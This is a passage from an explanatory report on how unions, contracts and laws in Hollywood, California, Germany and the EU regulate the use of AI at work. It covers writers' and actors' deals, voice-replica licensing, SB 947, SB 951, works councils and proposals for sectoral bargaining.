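Writers at every level in the table lose something, but a newcomer who earns $60,000 a year can no longer build up any protection against a year without work. The union defends the change by saying the old rules were unaffordable. Employer contributions cover the average cost of care only for writers who earn nearly $190,000 or more, so studios' payments on high earners' work already subsidize everyone else. John August, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, said in TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* that the new threshold was a compromise to avoid a larger increase, which would have risked pushing more writers off the plan.

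Leaders can also have interests that members and staff don't share, because a union is an employer too. Dozens of the writers' union's staff in Los Angeles went on strike in February 2026 and were still striking when members ratified the contract in April. Their demands included AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The staff union said the strikers had lost their health insurance, Ulaby reports.

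### Whether the writers gave up too much on AI

The 2026 deal gave the writers' union money for its health fund but little on AI beyond notice of some training licenses. The fund had lost $122 million in two years, or $61 million a year. The studios' new contributions come to about $280 million over four years, or $70 million a year. That would cover losses at the recent rate with little left over, which helps explain why the union also agreed to cut benefits.

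Timing is part of the case for the trade. The union thought its 2023 AI protections needed few changes, and studios were not close to licensing scripts to AI companies. A $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI had just collapsed after OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that he expected studios to avoid major licenses until courts decided whether AI companies need permission to train on creative work.

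Licensing income would also have had to be very large for the writers' share to match the health money. If writers had won 30 percent, studios would have needed to sell about $930 million of licenses in four years to give them $280 million.

Critics thought the union should have fought for more. World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the Writers Guild of America sellout contract!* (2026) complained that leaders had settled without asking members to authorize a strike. It also warned that a four-year term would separate the writers' next negotiations from the actors', letting studios deal with each union alone. But the actors also accepted a four-year term, so the two contracts expire within two months of each other in 2030.

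The longer term was still a real concession. It was the studios' main demand, and once the writers agreed to it, the studios could press the actors to follow. Labor negotiators call this pattern bargaining. The actors had their own reasons to settle, including a merger of their two pension plans. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that some members had failed to qualify for benefits because employers' contributions were split between the two plans.

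The studios' argument on licensing supports the union's position better than their own. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios declined to set a payment because none of them had an imminent deal. But a studio with no plans to sell licenses loses nothing by promising writers a share of the income. If the two sides couldn't agree on a percentage, they could have let an arbitrator set one when the first license was signed. The union was probably right to put health insurance first, but it could have asked for this promise without giving up much of the health money.

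### Selling access to members' voices

Unions usually bargain with employers over work that members already do. SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements with AI companies that want to copy members' voices and sell the use of those copies. In January 2024 it signed one with Replica Studios, an Australian company that made synthetic voices for video games. SAG-AFTRA said the deal would let game studios working with Replica "access top SAG-AFTRA talent".

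The agreement required performers' consent and set minimum terms, but several well-known game actors were furious. The union said "affected members" had approved it. Elias Toufexis, who has acted in Starfield and Deus Ex, replied that nobody had asked him, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Video game actors speak out after union announces AI voice deal*. Another actor, Xander Mobus, wrote, "You ain't licensors, you are a labor union!" In GamesRadar's *Starfield, Baldur's Gate 3, and Diablo 4 actors slam union's "first deal* (2024), Steve Blum said he knew of nobody in the voice acting community who had approved it.

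Crabtree-Ireland replied for the union that the deal built on terms "80% of our members" had approved a month earlier, referring to the 2023 film and television contract. About 78 percent of voters had approved that contract, but those yes votes came from only 30 percent of eligible members, who had not voted on a deal with Replica.

The union made its later agreements with more visible input from performers. One was with Narrativ, which lets advertisers use voice replicas in online audio ads. According to SAG-AFTRA, a performer sees the draft of each ad before accepting it, sets a price above a union minimum, and can leave the platform to have the replica deleted. A committee of working commercial performers approved the terms, but the full membership did not vote on them.

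Voice actors own and run Ethovox, which is building a general voice model from many performers' recordings. Performers who take part get session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the model lasts, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*.

SAG-AFTRA acknowledges on its page about Ethovox that not every voice actor will want to work with AI companies, but argues that such agreements make sure "the choice is yours to make". This is a good argument when applied to an actor who sells a replica, but a weaker one when applied to colleagues who lose work to it.

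Suppose ten voice actors record 1,000 ads a year between them at $500 each. One licenses a replica of her voice, which takes over 300 of the other nine actors' ads at $300 each. She gains $90,000 and they lose $150,000. She consented and got a fair fee, but the ten actors together lose $60,000, which the advertisers save. Unions exist largely because one worker's choice to accept less can hurt the rest, so a union has to consider more than whether each worker consents.

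Refusing to sign might not have protected the other nine, because a company could buy voices from non-union performers without paying a minimum price. But the union could have limited how many ads a replica may record, or sent part of each fee to performers who lost work. Under the Narrativ deal, companies pay health and retirement contributions on replica earnings, which benefits the plans but also gives the union a reason to want more replica work.

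Good contract terms also don't guarantee that a company will stay in business. Replica closed in June 2025 after it failed to become profitable or raise enough money, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025).

### Unions as monopolies and as a voice for workers

Economists have long disagreed about whether unions benefit anyone but their members. Freeman and Medoff (1979) argued in *The Two Faces of Unionism* that unions act both as monopolies and as a collective voice for workers. As monopolies, unions raise members' pay above the competitive level, so employers hire fewer people, and unions may also insist on unnecessary work. As a collective voice, they tell managers what is going wrong, which gives workers an alternative to quitting.

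Workers need a collective voice for two reasons. Many workplace conditions affect everyone, so each person is tempted to let someone else complain. Complaining alone is also risky, because an employer can fire whoever speaks up. A nurse who reports that a sepsis alert is usually wrong helps every nurse on the ward, and a union makes it safer for her to report it.

Freeman and Medoff concluded that US unions did not, on balance, reduce efficiency or equality. Lewin, in *Unionism and Employment Conflict Resolution*, doubted that the benefits of voice fully offset the costs of monopoly, and thought Freeman and Medoff had paid too little attention to power. Freeman (2005), in *What Do Unions Do?*, conceded that their work had left out unions in other countries. Their data also predate modern AI by decades, so their conclusion can't settle whether AI clauses are good for the public. The distinction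 between voice and monopoly is still useful because one clause can involve both. Requiring an editor to check AI reports exposes errors and also guarantees work for editors.

Their theory also predicts which workers a union will favor. A non-union employer worries most about employees who might leave, who tend to be young. A union has to win votes from the whole bargaining unit, so its older members have more influence. The New York printers' lifetime job guarantees of 1974 fit this prediction well.

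### Insiders and outsiders

A related theory concerns people who don't have the job yet. In *Insiders versus Outsiders*, Lindbeck and Snower (2000) argue that current employees (insiders) can hold out for more than equally capable outsiders would accept, because replacing an employee is expensive. The employer has to recruit and train someone new, and may owe severance pay. Outsiders take no part in negotiating insiders' terms.

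Suppose it costs an insurer $20,000 to replace a claims handler, and handlers typically stay for four years. A current handler can ask for up to $5,000 a year more than an equally good applicant before the insurer would save money by replacing her. If an AI assistant lets newcomers learn the job quickly and cuts the replacement cost to $8,000, her advantage shrinks to $2,000 a year. She therefore has a reason to oppose the assistant even if it does none of her work, though an inexperienced applicant might welcome it.

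The screenwriters' contract creates a similar conflict. A new writer willing to rewrite an AI screenplay for a high-budget film for $50,000 can't offer to do so, because the studio must pay at least $126,899. Some newcomers may miss a first credit. But if they could all undercut the minimum, established writers would have to do the same, and newcomers would soon be entering a trade that paid much less. A minimum fee therefore helps outsiders more than a guarantee limited to current staff, because anyone who gets in later receives it.

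### People who have no vote

Non-union workers can gain if their employers copy union terms to keep staff or avoid a union drive. They can also lose if automation that a union blocks in one workplace goes ahead faster in theirs.

Data labelers, who sort and grade the material that AI companies use to train models, are further removed from the bargaining. Kenyan contractors who labeled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI took home at most about $2 an hour. The Hollywood contracts regulate how studios use AI but contain no terms covering the people who helped make it. A ban on AI would reduce labelers' work without improving their conditions. They need bargaining power of their own, and in 2023 more than 150 content moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union.

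Members of the public sometimes gain from a clause and sometimes pay for it.

| Rule | Who gains besides members | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks AI-written news | Readers who rely on its accuracy | Readers who would accept errors for speed |
| Nurses may override an AI alert | Patients, when the nurse is right | Patients, when the software is right |
| A person leads each reading group | Pupils who learn better from a person | Pupils whom an AI tutor would teach better |
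| A person answers every claims call | Callers who want to talk to someone | Callers who want a quick answer, and customers who pay for the staff |
| Ports pay a royalty on containers | Few people | Shippers, and eventually shoppers |

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether members would still want the rule if AI did the work better and more cheaply. Many journalists and nurses would, because their jobs depend on the rule, but readers and patients might not. So when a clause based on AI's mistakes gets weaker as AI improves, the public can benefit even though the union loses. For now, requiring someone to check a news tool that invents lobbying groups serves both readers and reporters.

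Each member of the public often loses too little to fight over. If keeping 300 claims handlers at $60,000 each costs an insurer $18 million a year, and it passes the whole cost on to two million customers, each customer pays $9 a year. Few customers would go to a meeting over $9, while each handler could lose a salary.

The employer may oppose the clause and so protect customers indirectly, but only if competition prevents it from raising prices. Industry-wide bargaining can remove this protection, because if every large insurer accepts the same clause, they can all charge the extra $9.

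### Laws and company policies have their own sponsors

It would be unfair to compare union contracts with an ideal rule that serves everyone equally, because laws can also protect people with jobs at the expense of people without them. Lindbeck and Snower note that insiders usually make up most of the electorate in rich countries and often use their political influence to make dismissal more expensive.

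AI companies and their investors are organized too. In 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. A company's own AI policy usually reflects narrower interests than a law or a contract does, because managers can write it without the agreement of workers or customers.

Unions sometimes represent people beyond their membership. In *What Do Unions Do*, Freeman and Medoff describe unions as an important political voice for some of society's weakest groups. A union that campaigns against AI-generated errors may be the only organized group with both inside knowledge of a newsroom and a reason to publicize its failures. But members' dues pay for the campaign, and readers can't vote out union leaders who pursue something readers don't want.

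### Bargaining for the public

Some US unions bring the public's demands into contract talks, a practice supporters call bargaining for the common good. Teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, drew up demands with parents and community groups for their 2013 negotiations. In 2019 Los Angeles teachers struck for six school days and won smaller classes, more librarians, and a full-time nurse in every school.

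These gains helped pupils, but they also created jobs for union members. Another term of the Los Angeles settlement, legal help for immigrant families, created no such jobs. A demand that brings members no money or jobs is better evidence that a union is acting for others. By that standard, the teachers' ban on training AI with pupils' data is good evidence, even though AI companies fund the union's teacher training.

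US labor law makes this harder for private-sector unions, which have to connect the public's interest to working conditions, as Politico's journalists did over false AI-generated reports.

The insurer's union could try the same approach by proposing that every caller choose between a person and the AI system, and that the insurer publish how many choose each, how long they wait, and how many claims the system gets wrong. The insurer would probably have to bargain over how the choice affected staffing, though not over customer service in general. The results would show whether callers wanted what the handlers wanted. If most callers chose the AI system and it handled their claims well, the union would have a weaker argument for keeping all 300 jobs, but it could still bargain over retraining and severance for those laid off.

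## Choosing between a contract and a law

The insurer's union might spend months bargaining for callers' right to reach a person. California put a similar right into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 in September 2026. The law requires a business to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), explains that the law applies to large businesses during business hours. The CWA sponsored the bill, partly to protect its members' call center jobs.

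The law gives customers of a large business this right whether or not its staff have a union, but it doesn't protect anyone's job. If only a fifth of callers asked for a person, the insurer might need about 120 handlers instead of 600. A clause in the handlers' own agreement could protect the other 480, or at least get them severance, but it wouldn't help people who call a different insurer.

### How the actors' contract became law

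Film actors ratified their first detailed rules on digital replicas in December 2023. Less than a year later, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had supported, AB 2602 and AB 1836. Both took effect on January 1, 2025.

AB 2602 takes a phrase from the actors' contract, which requires a "reasonably specific description" of what a replica will do. The law applies to agreements that let a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done. A court won't enforce such a term if it lacks that description and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated it nor a union agreement that covers replicas. The law therefore mainly helps performers the union contract doesn't cover.

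Suppose the hotel clerk from the earlier example works on a non-union film and signs, without a lawyer, a form that allows "any use" of her replica. Under AB 2602, the producer can't rely on that term to put the replica in new scenes. If the form had described three days of further scenes as the clerk, the producer could have enforced it. The law sets no fee for those scenes, while under the union contract she would have earned $4,500.

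Under AB 1836, a company that uses a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the rights holder's permission owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as satire and biography. Like the contract's consent rules, the law would not have helped the actors who imitated Darth Vader, because James Earl Jones's family had agreed to the AI voice.

Under a New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, advertisers must conspicuously disclose an invented, or "synthetic", performer if they know an ad contains one. The law took effect in June 2026, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. It defines a synthetic performer much as the actors' contracts do, but it requires only a label, whereas the commercials contract makes advertisers pay for using one. A label costs almost nothing unless customers dislike it, but the law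 also binds advertisers that have never signed a union contract.

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over replicas of their own voice and likeness. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The 2025 version would limit a living adult's license to ten years and require it to include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. It would exempt licenses under a collective agreement that addresses replicas from both requirements.

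That version would override some state laws, but not those on digital replicas that existed by January 2, 2025, the day after California's took effect. California has since updated its likeness laws, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A federal act with the same cutoff date might override those updates.

### California's worker laws of 2026

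Newsom had vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 7, on the use of AI to manage workers. HR Dive reports that the bill, which passed both chambers in September 2025, would have regulated AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. In his veto message that October, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also thought forthcoming privacy rules partly covered the subject, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

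Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, whose main rules concern discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, along with three other workplace laws, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

As enacted, *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and describe the employee's data on request. The law also bars employers from using automated systems to break labor or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status (such as race or religion), or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. These rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

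The human check could be weak. The reviewer may use personnel files or witness interviews, but may also use the data that produced the system's output. If the insurer's software flags a handler for slow calls, a manager could look at the same call times and agree, without discovering that she handles the most complicated claims. The law's rule on proof is more useful. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

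California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff. Under SB 951, if AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the employer must also identify in the notice the job functions it will automate. The state must publish summaries of these notices and report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the thresholds for a notice unchanged. An employer generally needs at least 75 workers at a site and must lay off at least 50 of them within 30 days, unless it is closing or moving. Montefiore's layoff of 12 nurses would not have required a notice. The employer is also the first to judge whether AI caused the layoff, and the Washington booksellers' clause could fail over the same question. A California Assembly committee helped by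 widening the test, which had covered only layoffs caused entirely by automation, to include those it caused "in substantial part".

The legislature had considered stronger versions of these bills.

| Law | What it requires | What lawmakers removed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person corroborates discipline or dismissal based mainly on an automated system | Workers' right to sue, a copy of 12 months of their data, and rules on "deactivation" |
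| SB 951 | Layoff notices identify the work that automation will take over | 90 days' notice, first claim on other jobs at larger employers, and notice when automation ends hiring |
| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or collect neural data | Employees' express right to sue |

Deactivation is how app companies such as Uber dismiss drivers, so removing it from the bill weakened protection for people who work through apps. The notice about hiring would have exposed the passive automation that worries Yale's union. Without it, an employer can eliminate hundreds of jobs without ever filing an AI notice, by not replacing people who leave.

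Amendments to AB 1883 left it unclear whether employees can sue, and a court may have to decide. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says the amendments removed that right, but the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) still lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty".

A fourth law, AB 1331, generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Other California laws of 2026 resemble contract clauses that unions have sought elsewhere. The state federation says SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, similar to what the union at the University of Massachusetts had proposed for its members. AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals, similar to what Montefiore's nurses won.

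Under AB 2148, employees and contractors of public schools must be people. That may not protect the jobs of classroom aides who lead reading groups, since a district could argue that an AI tutor is a product rather than a contractor.

Employers opposed the main bills. The California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reports, and California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objects that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications". The objection has some basis, because the bill applies to employers of any size and to statistical tools not marketed as AI, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out. But an employer has to give the notice only if it relies mainly on such a tool to punish or fire someone, which is not a low-risk use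 for that person.

### Comparing contracts and laws

| Question | Example from a contract | Example from a law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Article 72 covers writers at companies that signed the screenwriters' agreement | SB 947 covers employees of public and private employers across California |
| How quickly does it arrive? | The writers won Article 72 less than five months after their strike began | SB 947 takes effect almost two years after both chambers passed SB 7 |
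| How detailed is it? | Game companies pay for a replica's dialogue by the line, at about ten words a line | AB 2602 requires a description of the replica's use but sets no price |
| How do people revise it? | Actors closed gaps in their 2023 terms in the next contract | McNerney needed a new bill and a second round of votes after the SB 7 veto |
| Who enforces it? | Politico's journalists took their own grievance to arbitration | The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces SB 947 |
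| What does a violation cost? | An East Coast port terminal pays $10,000 a day | An employer pays a civil penalty of $500 per violation of SB 947 |
| How long does it last? | The film actors' agreement expires on June 30, 2030 | AB 2602 has no end date, but the state could repeal it |

The law's greatest advantage is coverage. California has about 18 million payroll jobs, almost three times the number of workers nationwide whose union contracts have any provision on tracking technology (roughly estimated at 6.3 million).

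Enforcement is a weaker point for laws. California's Labor Commissioner already handles claims for unpaid wages. In 2024 the state auditor found that these claims often took two years or more to decide, although state law allows at most 135 days. Politico's journalists waited 464 days for a ruling, which was slow but probably faster than many workers could expect from the state.

The penalties differ too. Suppose the insurer fires a handler because software scored her calls as too slow, and nobody checks the score. The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500, or about two days' pay on a salary of $60,000. Most union contracts require just cause for dismissal, so an arbitrator could reinstate her with back pay, or $30,000 after six months. CDF Labor Law says the Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement, but the handler would have to persuade the state to take her case.

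A law works best when the right rule is nearly the same in every workplace. Warehouse workers and professors, for example, have much the same interest in not having cameras in the bathroom. A contract is better for setting the number of operators for a row of cranes or the fee for dialogue performed by an actor's digital replica, because the negotiators know the industry and can change the figure every few years.

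Unions can also trade a legal right for something they value more. SB 947 does not apply to a union agreement that explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The vetoed SB 7 had a similar exemption, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The handlers' union could exchange the written notices for a rule that supervisors listen to a sample of calls before any dismissal. The law does not define how much protection the agreement must provide, so a weak union might accept much less.

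### What federal law lets states do

A state can't combine both approaches by ordering most private employers to bargain over AI, because federal labor law preempts, or displaces, such a state law. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate conduct that the NLRA arguably protects or prohibits. In 1976 it added that states may not interfere with economic pressure that Congress meant to leave to unions and employers. California therefore probably could not require the insurer to negotiate over its AI system or send a deadlock to an arbitrator. It could do both for state and local employees, whom the NLRA does not cover.

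States can still set minimum standards for both union and non-union workplaces. After a poultry company closed its plant in Winslow, Maine, the state tried to make it pay workers a week's wages for each year of service. The company argued that the state was interfering with bargaining. In *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled for Maine. The state's law exempted workers whose contract dealt with severance pay. SB 947 and SB 951 look like this kind of standard, so they have a good chance of surviving an NLRA challenge.

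California went further in 2025 with AB 288, which would have let a state board handle some private-sector union cases if the National Labor Relations Board failed to act. The federal board sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge blocked the law while the case continued. A court had blocked a similar New York law a month earlier.

State AI laws also face opposition in Washington for reasons unrelated to labor law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to block it or Congress to override it. Congress does not appear to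 have passed a general ban on state AI laws since then.

A federal ban on state AI laws would not ordinarily cancel a contract between a union and an employer, because federal labor law makes such contracts enforceable. If Congress overrode AB 2602, union actors would keep their consent rights until at least 2030, while non-union performers could lose theirs.

### Germany's works councils

German law lets employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff elect a works council, which has legal rights to information, consultation or consent. The council is separate from the union and cannot call a strike. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that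 way.

If a German employer and its works council can't agree on a monitoring system, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The employer has to wait for that decision, whereas a US employer at an impasse can put its last offer into effect. If the German employer introduces the system before the committee decides, the council can ask a court to stop it.

Under a 2021 reform, the law presumes that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The council and employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost. Kaiser's agreement doesn't provide funding for an expert.

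The right over monitoring has limits, as a Hamburg labor court showed in January 2024. A company had let employees use ChatGPT in a web browser with their own accounts and had issued guidelines for using it. The works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused because the company could not see what employees did in their private accounts and so could not monitor them through ChatGPT. It also held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work rather than their general conduct in the workplace, and an employer can decide alone how work is done.

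An employer that buys company accounts with usage logs would probably need the council's consent. But the ruling shows a weakness in basing a right over AI on surveillance, because a chatbot that monitors nobody might still eliminate half the jobs in an office. When a German company with more than 20 employees makes a major change of that kind, its works council can usually force it to accept a "social plan" with terms such as severance pay, but can't veto the change. This resembles effects bargaining in the US, except that in Germany the conciliation committee can impose the payments.

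Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, because employees have to organize an election to get one. Councils are rare in small firms.

### European rules on informing workers

The European Union's AI Act requires employers to tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk AI system at work, whether or not they have a union or works council. Employers must also tell any representatives the workers have. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks based on people's behavior or traits, and evaluating performance.

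The Act gives workers less than Politico's contract does. This provision requires the employer to inform them, but not to negotiate or wait 60 days. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it until December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act lets countries and collective agreements set rules that are better for workers, so a union doesn't have to wait for the duty to take effect.

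The EU moved faster on emotion recognition. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company. California's AB 1883 sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation. If the insurer used AI to detect anger in 600 handlers' voices, and each handler counted as one violation, it would owe at most $300,000, which would matter to a small firm but probably not to a national insurer.

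The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to couriers and drivers who work through apps. A person, not an algorithm, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, a protection that California removed from SB 947. Platforms must also explain their automated systems to workers and their representatives. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives if they need one.

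A directive generally binds private companies only after each country puts it into national law, and the deadline for this was December 2, 2026. There will probably be no reliable count of the countries that met it until the European Commission sends its first enforcement letters, which it often does a month or two after a deadline. In a country that is late, a courier may have to rely on older national law. Spain, for example, has since 2021 required companies in every industry, not only platforms, to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions.

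### Proposals to make bargaining stronger

Some US researchers would rather give workers more power to negotiate than write AI rules into law. In its November 2026 proposals, the Economic Policy Institute argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need. It recommends strengthening collective bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act.

The PRO Act would change several rules that weaken bargaining over AI, though its main provisions do not concern AI. Employers could no longer hire permanent replacements for strikers, and those that broke the law could face civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. If a new union and an employer couldn't agree on a first contract, an arbitration panel could set the terms. The insurer's newly organized handlers could then get an AI clause even if management refused to sign one, as long as the panel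 thought it reasonable.

The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) argues that more union members are sometimes not enough. It favors sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry instead of one employer. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes both sectoral bargaining and industry standard boards, which are public bodies that set minimum terms.

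Sectoral bargaining can extend an agreement to many workers who don't belong to a union. Only about one in ten French employees is a union member, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees in France, largely because the government can extend an agreement to every employer in an industry. In the US, the share of employees covered by agreements is almost the same as the share who belong to unions. A US insurance agreement on the French model could cover claims handlers at companies that have never had a union. It would also address an employer's complaint that an AI clause helps its competitors, because the clause would bind those competitors too.

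Employers object to both ideas. The US Chamber of Commerce opposes the PRO Act, partly because arbitrators could impose a first contract that neither the employer nor its workers had approved. An industry-wide rule can also suit large companies while burdening small ones. A national insurer could afford to audit its AI system every year, but a brokerage with twelve employees might have to give up AI or close. Higher thresholds or simpler duties for small firms would address much of this problem, but large firms could still pass a shared cost on to customers.

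California has tried a version of a standards board in its fast-food industry. A 2022 law created a council to set wages and working conditions across large chains. Restaurant companies gathered enough signatures to put the law to a statewide vote, and in 2023 they settled for a narrower one. Fast-food workers got a minimum wage of $20 an hour from April 2024. The council can raise it within limits, but on most other conditions it can only propose standards to state agencies. It could probably recommend rules on AI scheduling but not impose them.

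States have more freedom with workers whom the NLRA excludes. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a system that lets app-based drivers unionize and negotiate terms for the whole ride-hailing industry, subject to state approval. California passed its own law for drivers in 2025. An algorithm assigns these drivers their trips and can cut off their work, so AI is likely to be central to any negotiation.

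Federal reform is less likely. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, notes that Republicans have repeatedly blocked stronger labor laws. *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, in the magazine In These Times, urges the incoming Democratic Congress to make the bill a priority. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but it never got through the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto it. States are likely to offer unions more opportunities before 2029, within the limits of preemption.

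### Risks outside the workplace

Even much stronger bargaining would not address some of the largest AI risks. A contract binds an employer in its dealings with its workers. If someone uses an AI model to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid, no clause about notice or staffing applies, and the victims may have no connection to the company that built the model. Employment law has the same limit, because it also governs the relationship between an employer and its workers.

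California regulates some of these risks separately. Newsom signed AB 1864 on the same day as the four workplace laws. It requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Regulators need this authority over developers because a hospital or newspaper that uses a model usually can't test it for dangerous capabilities.

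SB 53 relies on workers to report certain catastrophic dangers at AI companies, and it protects employees who do. A union at a developer could add protections in its contract, including a right to refuse work on a system that had failed a safety test. These protections might help workers expose a danger that managers had hidden. But the contract would not bind a rival developer, or stop someone from misusing a model that anyone can download.

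People affected by job losses across the economy may also fall outside both systems. A graduate who can't find a first job because employers use AI has no contract to enforce and no employer to complain about. Severance clauses and layoff notices don't help her. Unemployment insurance usually requires a work history, so she would need a public program for people who haven't yet had a job.
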